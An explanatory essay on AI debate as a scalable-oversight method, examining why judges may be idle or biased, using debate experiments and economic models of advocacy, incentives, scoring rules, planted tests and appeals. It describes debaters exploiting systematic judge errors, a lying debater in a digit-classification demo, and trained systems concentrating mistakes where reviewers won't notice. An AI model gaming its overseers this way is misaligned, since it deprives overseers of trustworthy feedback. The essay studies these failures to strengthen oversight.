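# Can judges in AI debate and oversight be both attentive and impartial?

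## What does the judge do in AI debate, and how can it be idle or biased?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. The verdict can serve as an answer. It can also be used in training, where the winning debater gets a reward that makes it more likely to argue that way again. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the scheme at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later work starts from their outline.

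AI debate is designed for a judge who knows less than the debaters. This gap in knowledge allows two kinds of failure. The judge may check nothing, so that the verdict repeats a stronger system's claims, or may lean towards one side for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Answers that people cannot check

Developers already train language models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, the model only learns to sound truthful, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that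 writes code for judges who can't tell what the code will do by reading it.

Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can label a photograph, so a model can learn by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but anyone can recognise a good one, so a model can learn from approval. On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until one of them makes a claim the person can assess.

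*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time. Researchers also use the term for the methods meant to solve this problem, including debate and iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as building the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions.

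### One debate, from question to reward

The 2018 proposal uses the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, first answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which would make Alaska the winner if the debate ended there. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, or until they reach a limit on the number of statements. The judge then picks a winner, following an instruction such as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. After training, the developers can skip the argument and use the opening answer.

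In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) describes a finer-grained reward. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater arguing for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent gets a small negative one.

The judge hears only some of the considerations about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters follow a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. Each debater picks the line on which the opponent is weakest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a single move by two masters can still count the score at the end and say who won. Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which they label their central claim. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and the answer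 will depend on the judge as well as the debaters.

They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. Replace the human by an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, $H$ answers the problems in the class P. If someone hands it a proposed solution to check, it reaches the class NP. If two perfect players take turns, one trying to make $H$ output "yes" and the other "no", the outcome has the form

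$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where $q$ is the question and each $x$ is a statement. With polynomially many turns this covers PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory however long they take. It is an impressive amount of leverage for a weak judge. But $H$ performs its check every time and has no leanings, so the theorem assumes away both failures.

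Michael and colleagues ran debates with human debaters and judges about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and could support them with short verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and chose whether to stop or accept a small penalty for another round.

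### Taking one debater away

Michael and colleagues tested what the second debater adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge questions the expert before accepting or rejecting the answer. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a capable system argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. Their human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies.

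That gap is less informative than it looks. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that it only shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear a single side that is wrong half the time. The one-sided setup also doesn't match how people use AI systems, since nobody who asks a chatbot a question assigns it a random answer to argue for.

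In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, obtained this condition by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the same large language model (LLM) picked when asked directly.

If a judge simply believes the AI, the judge is right half the time in ordinary consultancy, but exactly as often as the AI is in open consultancy. For the model that Kenton and colleagues used as consultant, that would have been 88% on reading questions where the judge could not see the source text, 84% on text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% on questions with images. In debate, the judge can't believe both systems because they contradict each other. A judge who doesn't check has to choose some other way, perhaps by which system spoke first or wrote more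 fluently.

### Idle judges and biased judges

A judge is idle if its verdict does not depend on any checking of its own. Laziness is the obvious cause. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge ended the debate too early, either after a single round or right after switching answers, so nobody could rebut the judge's final reasoning. Fatigue has the same effect. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate of 100 statements in which a person can keep only three in view at a time.

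Inability is the less obvious cause. Their example is a proof running to thousands of pages in a branch of mathematics the judge has never met. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake, and the other says that it follows trivially from Theorem 14.2. If the debaters cannot reduce this dispute to an inference the judge can follow, the judge may concentrate throughout and still defer, that is, accept an answer because the AI gave it. An observer can't tell this judge from a bored one by the verdicts alone, but higher pay might help a bored judge and would not help one who can't follow the argument.

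A biased judge leans one way for reasons other than the evidence. The judge may have an interest in the outcome, like an employee whose bonus depends on the product passing review or an inspector paid per fault found. The judge may also have held a belief about the question before hearing any arguments. Irving and colleagues warn that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a direct test with judges recruited for their mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19.

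The bias may instead be a systematic error that the judge makes reliably on one kind of claim, without any motive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that AI judges were prone to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers had every debate judged twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones when the judge's verdicts are used in training. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many debates because they reward honest and dishonest debaters equally often, whereas a systematic error rewards a debater every time one finds it. In a small demonstration in the 2018 paper, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge,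 an image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the pixels came from a debate in which the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Its mistakes were spread fairly evenly with random pixels, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink, and the liar exploited this.

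A judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions may be wrong quite often on the questions that debaters choose to ask it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, argues that any bound on human error has to hold for the questions that arise in debates between trained systems, and these may look nothing like the questions people normally encounter.

An impartial judge has no leaning toward either side, which is different from knowing nothing about the subject. Ignorance often removes one source of leaning, because the judge has no prior opinion to protect, but it also removes much of the judge's means of checking the arguments. It doesn't guarantee impartiality either, since someone who knows nothing about a topic can still prefer the confident speaker. Michael and colleagues could easily get impartial judges because they used obscure fiction, and in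 91% of their debates the judge's opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. Such judges are harder to find for questions about vaccines or economic policy, where the people best able to check the arguments will often already have a view.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor measure

Suppose an AI system answers questions correctly 75% of the time, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or reject a right one, which is a false rejection.

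A judge who always defers is right 75% of the time and catches no errors. A careful checker who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the right answers has an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%. A rough checker who also catches half the errors but rejects a fifth of the right answers has an accuracy of 72.5%, which is lower than that of the judge who always defers.

In general, let $p$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers the judge catches and $r$ the share of right answers it rejects. Checking beats deferring only if

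$$r < c\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For a judge who catches half the errors of a system that is right 75% of the time, the limit on false rejections is about 17%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the limit drops to 2.6%. So the better the AI gets, the more likely a judge who does real work is to score lower than one who does none. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary scheme called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust contains no oversight, but with a truthful enough model it would beat any scheme that relies on a weak judge's own verdicts.

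Other measures separate these judges better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid accuracy because it would favour a judge that defaults to one verdict. They use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers, counting both how many it identified and how often its label was correct, and averages the two scores. A judge who never rejects anything gets zero on the wrong answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference, $\log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$, where $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and $p_{\bot}$ the probability it gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. It measures what the AI gains by being truthful. For the three judges above, with acceptance rates standing in for probabilities:

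| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.43 | 0 |
| Careful checker | 90% | 50% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Rough checker | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The zero is the important entry for training because if right and wrong answers earn the same reward, training doesn't push the AI toward right ones, however accurate the judge's record looks.

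Many experiments ask the judge for a probability as well as a verdict. This lets researchers test calibration, which is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Good calibration doesn't prove that the judge evaluated the arguments. A judge who knows that the AI is right 75% of the time can answer "75%" every time, without reading the debate, and be perfectly calibrated.

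The Brier score does better here because it rewards even rough checking over none. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. Saying "50%" every time scores 0.25, and saying "75%" every time scores 0.19. If they state the correct odds after each check, the careful checker can reach 0.15 and the rough checker 0.17.

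The rough checker's odds also show a problem with asking only for a yes or no. When it finds fault with an answer, that answer is still right 55% of the time, because right answers are so common to begin with. The checker would therefore be most accurate if it overruled its own findings and accepted everything, so rewarding it for accuracy would teach it to be idle.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful either. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance teaches the AI that flawed reasoning is fine, while a false rejection merely withholds a reward from a good answer. That seems right for scattered rejections, but less so if the judge keeps rejecting true answers of one kind, such as those it finds surprising, since the AI will then learn to stop giving them. A judge who catches half the errors today may also catch fewer once the system has trained against similar reviewers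 because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns, optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Does working mean taking sides?

*Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, proposes modelling the human judge with signal detection theory, a tool from psychology that splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before they say "wrong". An idle judge has no sensitivity. An interested or prejudiced judge may have plenty, and a criterion in the wrong place. (Not every lenient criterion is a bias: a judge who knows that the AI is usually right has a decent reason to start out inclined to accept.)

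In these terms, the question is whether whatever makes a judge more sensitive also shifts its criterion, biasing it toward one side. It might, because people read closely when they have a stake in the result or already hold a view they want to defend, and both are sources of bias. A judge with neither may have no reason to read the transcript at all.

Debate is partly a way around this, because the debaters take sides so the judge doesn't have to. They do the searching because they are rewarded for winning, and the judge can stay neutral. But the judge still has to follow the argument to its last step and compare two claims there. The five steps of the 2018 game include a reward for the debaters but none for the judge.

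## Why would a judge with no stake in the outcome make an effort?

A court judge facing a hard legal question can answer it in an hour or spend a week on it. The judge gives up the extra time, but almost all the benefit of a better ruling goes to other people. The economist Gordon Tullock concluded in 1971 that judges will therefore put in too little thought. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, builds a general account of official decision-making around this problem. He expects it to affect even dedicated public servants, because the public value of a slightly better decision on something like health care is far greater than the decision-maker's personal gain.

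Stephenson distinguishes between a decision-maker's default payoff, which they expect if they learn nothing more, and their research payoff, which they expect if they look further. The gap between the two is the incentive to look, and it has to outweigh the effort of looking. In AI oversight, anything that makes an unexamined verdict safer therefore weakens the judge's incentive to examine it, and an AI system that is usually right makes such a verdict very safe.

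A judge may not care which side wins and still care a great deal about being right, so nothing so far shows that impartiality itself reduces effort. The claim that it does comes from economists who studied investigators and officials, and it has to be adapted before it applies to judges.

### Why a neutral investigator stops looking

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an explanation of why courts and governments leave so much fact-finding to partisans. A defence lawyer doesn't volunteer evidence against the client, and nobody expects an industry minister to speak for the environment. The explanation starts with investigators' pay. An employer can verify the final decision but can't easily write a contract that specifies what counts as useful evidence, so the pay has to depend on the decision.

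A simplified version of the model has three possible decisions: A, B and the status quo. There may be evidence for A and, independently, evidence for B. Each search costs the investigator $K$ and finds evidence with probability $x$. If the evidence favours only one option, the decision maker picks that option. If the searches find nothing, or find evidence for both, the status quo stays. The investigator earns $w$ when A or B is chosen and nothing for the status quo, because paying for the status quo would reward an investigator who hadn't searched.

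An investigator who looks only for evidence on A expects $xw - K$. One who looks on both sides expects $2x(1-x)w - 2K$, because the money arrives only when exactly one of the two searches succeeds. Subtracting, the second search is worth

$$x(1-2x)\,w - K.$$

If $x$ is one half or more, this is negative at any wage. The second search is then at least as likely to cancel the first finding as to earn a reward where the first search failed, so no wage gets one person to investigate both sides. If $x$ is below one half, a high enough wage does, but the employer overpays. At $x = 0.4$ the wage must be at least $12.5K$, and the employer expects to pay $6K$ for work that costs the investigator $2K$.

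An alternative is to hire two partisans and pay each only when their own side wins. If the other also searches, each expects $x(1-x)w - K$ from searching, so a wage of $K/(x(1-x))$ is enough. The expected total payment is then $2K$, exactly the cost of the work, for both high and low values of $x$.

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, put the mechanism compactly: from the investigator's point of view, finding nothing is equivalent to finding two pieces of evidence that conflict. That makes the result narrower than "neutral people are lazy". If the employer could pay $K/x$ for each piece of evidence, one neutral investigator would do as well as two partisans. (The restriction on contracts may not be essential, though. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, and extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information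 provided.)

If evidence can be hidden, an investigator who finds support for both sides can discard half of it and still collect the wage. The second search is then worth $x(1-x)w - K$, which is positive for any $x$ below 1 if the wage is large enough. The employer gets the missing effort but receives a one-sided report.

Relying on partisans has drawbacks too. While looking for evidence for their own side, they may find evidence for the other, and they have no reason to mention it. Stephenson adds that they may fabricate evidence or duplicate each other's work. He also describes a case in which neither advocate does any research. A legislature will move from the status quo only if two separate facts point the same way, and each advocate can research only one of them. Neither makes the effort, because one fact alone achieves nothing and the opponent won't supply the other. AI debaters with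 access to the same source can avoid this problem because either of them can supply both facts.

Debate also avoids a difficulty that Beniers and colleagues found when they let advocates search over two periods. An advocate whose opponent has already found something may give up. The best this advocate can now achieve is the status quo, so the employer has to pay for the status quo too, and some of that money goes to advocates who did nothing useful. They propose that advocates search in turn, with the second one's reward depending on what the first one found. This removes the overpayment but leads to a slower decision or less searching. A two-sided AI debate has no status quo to fall back on. One debater wins and the other loses, so a debater can gain by refuting the opponent's evidence as well as by producing their own.

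### Officials who work because they care

Investigators in these models work for money, but many officials make an effort even though their salaries are flat. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) studies people such as social workers and police officers, whose actions barely affect their pay, and concludes that their employer should want them to be biased. Depending on the job, they should be either more favourable or more hostile to the people they deal with than the employer is.

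The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives the full model. An official must decide whether a client gets some benefit. Half of all clients deserve it. Extra effort makes the official's assessment more accurate, but the official bears the cost of that effort. The employer can fire an official whose mistake comes to light, which gives some incentive, but only if the wage is worth keeping, and that is expensive. So the employer prefers officials who also have a private reason to make the effort, which in this model comes from how they feel about the client's welfare. (A hostile official gains when the client loses.) The strength of this private reason depends on whether accuracy is good or bad for clients on average. Accuracy is good for them if

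$$\beta_1(1-\rho_1) + \beta_0(1-\rho_0) > 0.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is how much a deserving client gains from getting the benefit rather than being refused. $\beta_0$ is how much an undeserving client gains from being refused rather than getting the benefit, and it is negative if that client would like the benefit anyway. $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the probabilities that someone later corrects a mistake about a deserving or an undeserving client. Sympathetic officials work harder when the sum is positive, and hostile officials work harder when it is negative.

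Nobody wants heart bypass surgery they don't need, so both $\beta$s are positive and a doctor who cares about patients will diagnose carefully. With taxes, by contrast, the benefit is escaping an audit, and people who cheated value that more than honest people do. Taxpayers as a group would therefore prefer a careless inspector, so an inspector who makes the effort to be accurate is one who doesn't like them much.

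Visas and medical tests fall in between, because everyone wants them but the deserving want them more. Here the result depends on who complains. Prendergast compares this to a shop where an assistant makes random mistakes with change, and customers speak up when they get too little but some keep quiet when they get too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_0 = -4$. If nobody corrects mistakes, the sum is $+1$ and the employer should hire sympathetic officials. If complaints correct 40% of wrongful refusals but only 10% of wrongful approvals are discovered, the sum becomes $5 \times 0.6 - 4 \times 0.9 = -0.6$. Clients now gain from sloppy work, and hostile officials make more effort.

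Prendergast's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to their clients important and 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers, and he contrasts it with ethnographic descriptions of police officers as suspicious of everyone. This fits the theory, but it shows only that people in different jobs have different leanings, not that those leanings make them more accurate.

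Recruitment is also a problem. If an employer can't observe applicants' preferences, and those preferences vary widely enough, the job attracts both the people the employer most wants and the people it least wants. For example, someone who strongly disagrees with a welfare office's rules may take a job there in order to bend them. An organisation that recruited debate judges for how much they cared about the subject would risk attracting the same mix.

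### From gathering evidence to deciding

Both arguments rely on assumptions that may not hold for a debate judge. In the advocacy model, the investigator only supplies evidence, and the model assumes that someone else makes the best decision the evidence allows. Prendergast's official recommends an outcome, but in the 2004 draft the employer can see whatever the official found and insist on hearing it, so the official's bias affects how hard they look but can't distort what they report. A judge's private assessment of an argument is much harder to inspect, so a stake that makes a judge read more closely may also change what the judge concludes.

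*Optimal resort to court-appointed experts* models an impartial judge who wants to reach correct decisions and can appoint a neutral expert to help. The expert works harder when the judge does less, so the judge can rely on the expert to make up some of the difference. Even though the judge has no leaning and wants to be right, the judge generally puts in less effort than is socially optimal, and may call in experts too often. These results are theoretical, not measurements from courtrooms.

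Stephenson gets a similar result for an overseer who reviews an agency's decisions and can, with some effort, do its own research. If the agency's decision is already well informed, the overseer can expect a good outcome without doing research, so it is rational to defer. Stephenson adds that this deference may make the agency work harder, because it knows nobody will be checking closely for its mistakes. The US Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about magistrates who issue search warrants. But this only helps if the agency cares about the outcome, and an AI system trained to win an inattentive judge's approval has no such reason to be careful.

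One of Stephenson's examples seems at first to show that leanings make judges work. Three judges must decide whether a lower court was correct. At a glance, Democratic judges think the probability that it was correct is 75%, and Republican judges think it is 25%. A correct outcome is worth 100 to every judge, and a judge who establishes the right answer loses 40 in effort. On a panel of three Democrats, each expects 75 from upholding the ruling and 60 from doing the work, so nobody does it. A Republican sitting with two Democrats expects only 25 if they uphold the ruling, as they otherwise would, and 60 from finding the answer and showing it to them, so the Republican does the work.

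The prospect of being outvoted motivates this judge. Sitting alone, the same Republican will reverse the ruling without research, expecting 75. A strong opinion gives a judge a reason to investigate when somebody else controls the verdict. The judge in a debate usually controls it alone, so a strong opinion makes them more comfortable with the verdict they would give by default, and they have less reason to read on.

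### A small model of the judge's choice

In this illustrative model with invented numbers, a judge must choose between side A and side B. A correct verdict is worth $v$ to the judge and a wrong one is worth nothing. Checking reveals the truth but reduces the judge's payoff by $c$. The judge also gets an extra $b$ for choosing A, whether or not A is right. This could be a bonus from an interested employer or the satisfaction of seeing a favoured view win. Let $p$ be the probability the judge assigns to A being right before checking, and assume that $b$ is smaller than $v$, so that a judge who has learned the truth follows it.

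Without checking, a verdict for A is worth $pv + b$ and a verdict for B is worth $(1-p)v$. With checking, the judge expects $v + pb - c$. The gain from checking is therefore

$$v + pb - c - \max\{\,pv + b,\;(1-p)v\,\}.$$

If A is as likely to be right as wrong, a correct verdict is worth $v = 6$ to the judge, and the effort of checking subtracts $c = 2$, then a neutral judge expects 3 from guessing and 4 from checking. Checking therefore gains the judge 1. If the judge also has a stake in A, worth $b$ when the judge announces A, the gain from checking becomes $1 - 0.5b$. At $b = 2$, the judge is indifferent between checking and announcing A without checking. At $b = 3$, checking loses 0.5, so the judge just announces A.

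Now suppose there is an 80% chance that B is right, and checking takes slightly less effort ($c = 1.3$). A neutral judge expects 4.8 from saying B straight away and 4.7 from checking, so doesn't check. A judge who favours A ($b = 2$) also expects 4.8 from saying B straight away, but expects 5.1 from checking, so does check. Checking is worth more to this judge because there is a one-in-five chance of finding that A is right.

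| Stake in A ($b$) | Gain from checking, even odds, $c=2$ | Gain from checking, 80% against A, $c=1.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The effect of a stake depends on what the judge would say without checking. If that is B, the gain from checking is $p(v+b) - c$, which rises with the stake. If it is A, the gain is $(1-p)(v-b) - c$, which falls as the stake rises. So a stake encourages a judge to look for reasons to overturn an unwelcome answer, and discourages the same judge from questioning a welcome one. In the right-hand column, the stake eventually becomes large enough that the judge would say A without checking even though B is more likely, and from there the incentive to check declines.

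This selective checking can improve accuracy while making the errors worse for training. In a set of 100 cases with $v = 6$ and $c = 1.3$, suppose half lean 80% towards A and half lean 80% towards B. A neutral judge checks none of them and makes 20 mistakes, ten in favour of each side. A judge with $b = 2$ checks all the cases that lean towards B and none that lean towards A, and so makes only ten mistakes, all in favour of A. Anyone comparing accuracy would choose the interested judge, at 90% against 80%. But a debater in training would soon learn that the judge never checks a false claim for A if it looks plausible at first.

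The model also overstates how well the interested judge performs, because it assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that the judge is still unsure after checking and believes A is right with probability $q$. This judge does best by finding for A whenever $q$ exceeds $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{b}{2v}$. With $v = 6$ and $b = 2$, that threshold is one third, so the judge will find for A even when it believes B is nearly twice as likely to be right. When the evidence is ambiguous, the stake therefore affects both the amount of checking and the standard of proof.

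Whether a neutral judge checks depends on the value of a correct verdict ($v$), the effort of checking ($c$) and the odds. At even odds, the judge checks if $v$ is more than twice $c$. If the judge believes that one answer is 95% likely to be right, perhaps because a reliable AI system gave it, $v$ has to be more than twenty times $c$. A judge who doesn't check is idle because it has too little to gain from being right, not because it is neutral. A stake in one side is a poor substitute for that gain because it makes the judge check only when the answer is unwelcome.

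Economists have looked for ways to strengthen judges' incentive to make an effort without giving them a stake. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice*, argues that authorities think harder before taking a position if the positions they can take are restricted. A debate judge who has to name a winner can't give a noncommittal answer but can still guess. In *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017), a decision maker who can't pay two advisers gets the best results by committing to overreact to their reports. The advisers work because their findings will matter, but the decision then departs from what the evidence justifies. Stephenson describes this as a general difficulty, because the same rule has to make people both gather information and use it well, and it rarely does both perfectly. More direct remedies, such as paying judges for accuracy or allowing appeals, depend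 on finding out later who was right.

### What the debaters take over, and what they leave

Debate applies the advocacy result quite directly. Rewarding debaters for winning gives them a reason to look for evidence that a neutral investigator might not look for, even if the judge has no stake in the outcome.

In the small model, debate also strengthens the judge's incentive to check in two ways. It lowers $c$, the effort of checking, because a debater can point to the passage that decides the question, so the judge doesn't have to read everything. It can also keep the odds closer to even, because a judge can't just defer when two equally capable systems disagree and nothing shows which answer either would have given unprompted. With $v = 6$ and $c = 2$, checking gains the judge 1 at even odds but loses 1.7 at odds of 95%.

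But the judge may find another shortcut. Suppose the more fluent debater is right 70% of the time and noticing fluency takes no effort. Going by fluency is then worth 4.2, and checking is worth 4. The judge, who has no preference for either side, stops checking even though the debaters have done all the searching.

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models how such a judge affects the arguments in a lawsuit. Both sides already have all the evidence. Each proposes an interpretation of it, along with the damages that would follow, and the court picks the interpretation it finds more credible. If the court can always tell which is more likely, neither side gains by exaggerating, because the opponent would win with a slightly more honest interpretation. Both sides therefore propose the best interpretation, and the court reaches the right result even though it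 could not have constructed that interpretation itself.

A court that makes mistakes gets different arguments. The plaintiff wins with probability

$$\frac{L_P^{\lambda}}{L_P^{\lambda} + L_D^{\lambda}},$$

where $L_P$ and $L_D$ measure how well each side's interpretation fits the evidence and $\lambda$ measures how well the court can tell. Suppose the plaintiff's version fits twice as well. At $\lambda = 3$ the plaintiff wins 89% of the time, at $\lambda = 1$ the figure is 67%, and at $\lambda = 0$ the court is tossing a coin. Once the better interpretation no longer wins reliably, exaggeration becomes worth the risk, since a less credible claim may still succeed and pays more if it does. Froeb and colleagues show that both sides then shade their interpretations, usually by different amounts, and that the resulting bias favours the side whose story is less likely and more extreme. The bias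 disappears as the court gets better at telling the stories apart, or as the evidence grows.

The court in this model starts with no preference between the parties. Its verdicts become biased because it discriminates poorly and the parties adjust to that, so an idle judge can produce biased results without being biased. The model doesn't fit AI debate exactly, since debaters usually argue for fixed answers and can't choose how much to claim. But they can still choose how far to stretch their arguments, and a judge who rarely notices gives them little reason to hold back.

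The judge still has to read the whole debate and check the claim that decides it. Partisan debaters can make this easier, but they can't do it for the judge, because each would report that its own claim had passed. A larger reward for being right might have kept the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates from stopping too early, but whoever gives it has to know which verdicts were right.

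## Can a judge be paid for care without being paid for a side?

An employer can pay a judge for being right without giving it a reason to favour either side, but some payment rules still reward the judge for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the judge states how likely A is to be right and earns 10p for every percentage point it gave to the answer that turns out to be correct. A judge that believes A is 70% likely to be right expects to earn £5.80 by saying so (£7 seven times in ten, £3 otherwise), but £7 by claiming to be certain of A.

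### Paying for accuracy

Under a proper scoring rule, the judge earns most, on average, by stating exactly what it believes. The Brier score provides one. The employer pays

$$K\left(1-(p-y)^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest possible payment, $p$ is the stated probability that A is right, and $y$ is 1 if A is right and 0 if it isn't. A judge whose real belief is $q$ expects

$$K\left[\,1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2\,\right].$$

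The last term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when $p = q$. The rest of the expression grows as $q$ moves away from one half, so the judge also gains by becoming better informed.

A judge who guesses at 50% expects to earn $0.75K$, and one whose checking makes it right 90% of the time expects $0.91K$. If checking takes effort worth £1 to the judge, $K$ must be at least £6.25 to make checking worthwhile. If the employer scores only one case in ten, chosen at random after the verdicts are in, $K$ must be at least £62.50. At these minimums, the judge's average pay is £5.69 a case either way, because the larger payment comes a tenth as often. The employer can therefore avoid finding out the truth in most cases without paying the judge more on average.

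The payment has to be much larger when the AI is usually right. Suppose the judge knows that an answer is 95% likely to be correct, and the same £1 check still gives the right result nine times in ten:

| What the judge believes before checking | Smallest $K$, every case scored | Smallest $K$, one case in ten scored |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | £6.25 | £62.50 |
| 95% likely to be right | £83 | £834 |

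A simple bonus for a correct yes or no, however large, would not motivate this check, because the judge would accept the answer even after finding a fault. The Brier payment rewards the check because a judge that finds a fault can raise its expected payment by lowering its stated probability from 95% to 68%.

A scoring rule can outweigh a judge's interest in one side but doesn't remove it. If someone else pays the judge up to £1 in proportion to the probability it gives A, the judge does best by overstating that probability by $1/(2K)$, with $K$ in pounds. At $K = 6.25$, the overstatement is eight percentage points.

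These figures are minimums for a judge who can check and responds to money. A £6 bonus did not change accuracy in one experiment with human judges.

A harder problem is that somebody has to find out the true answers to the scored cases. That was easy in the debates about science-fiction stories, because the researchers had the text. Nobody has the true answer for a proof that runs to thousands of pages. The employer can use an expert's answer instead, but the judge is then paid for predicting the expert. If the judge spots a flaw that it knows the expert will miss, it earns more by not reporting it.

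### Questions with known answers

One way to pay a judge for care without paying for a side is to mix in cases where the employer already knows the answer and score only those. A judge who can't tell these from the others has to treat every case as a possible test.

If one case in ten is a test, $K$ must again be at least £62.50. But suppose the judge recognises four out of five tests, perhaps because they are tidier than real questions. Only about one in 46 of the cases that still look real is then a test, so $K$ must be at least £287.50 to make checking them worth £1 of effort. A judge who recognises every test will check only the tests, and its record will still look excellent.

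The tests may also be too easy. Employers need to know the answers, so they test judges on questions that people can already settle, but debate is meant for questions that people can't. Trained debaters will look for the kinds of claims the judge gets wrong, and a fixed set of test questions may include none of them.

Planting a mistake in a real case avoids part of this problem. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) discusses a contract, proposed by the economist Rahman, that tests a cashier by adding $20 to the register and seeing whether the cashier reports the surplus. The paper points out that the equivalent for a factory inspector would be for the regulator to encourage some plants to pollute more, which may be impractical. Putting an error into an AI's answer is much easier. But it is difficult to make the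 planted errors resemble the ones a trained system would use, which are the errors people are worst at noticing.

### Appeals

Appeals give the party hurt by a judge's mistake the job of finding it. *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) models how the threat of an appeal restrains judges, some of whom have a private reason to reach the wrong decision.

In their model the judge learns who is right simply by hearing the case, but can't prove it. Each party may find proof, and hides any that helps the opponent. If neither party produces proof, a biased judge can rule the wrong way and nobody can tell. The loser can then pay for an appeal, which uncovers whatever the winner hid. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a party finds the proof, $\alpha$ the share of judges who are biased, $V$ the biased judge's private benefit from a wrong decision, and $R$ what a reversal costs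 the judge. An appeal costs the loser $H$ and is worth $U$ if it succeeds. Appeals restrain the biased judge only if

$$R > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,V \quad\text{and}\quad H < \frac{\mu\alpha}{\mu\alpha + 1-\mu}\,U.$$

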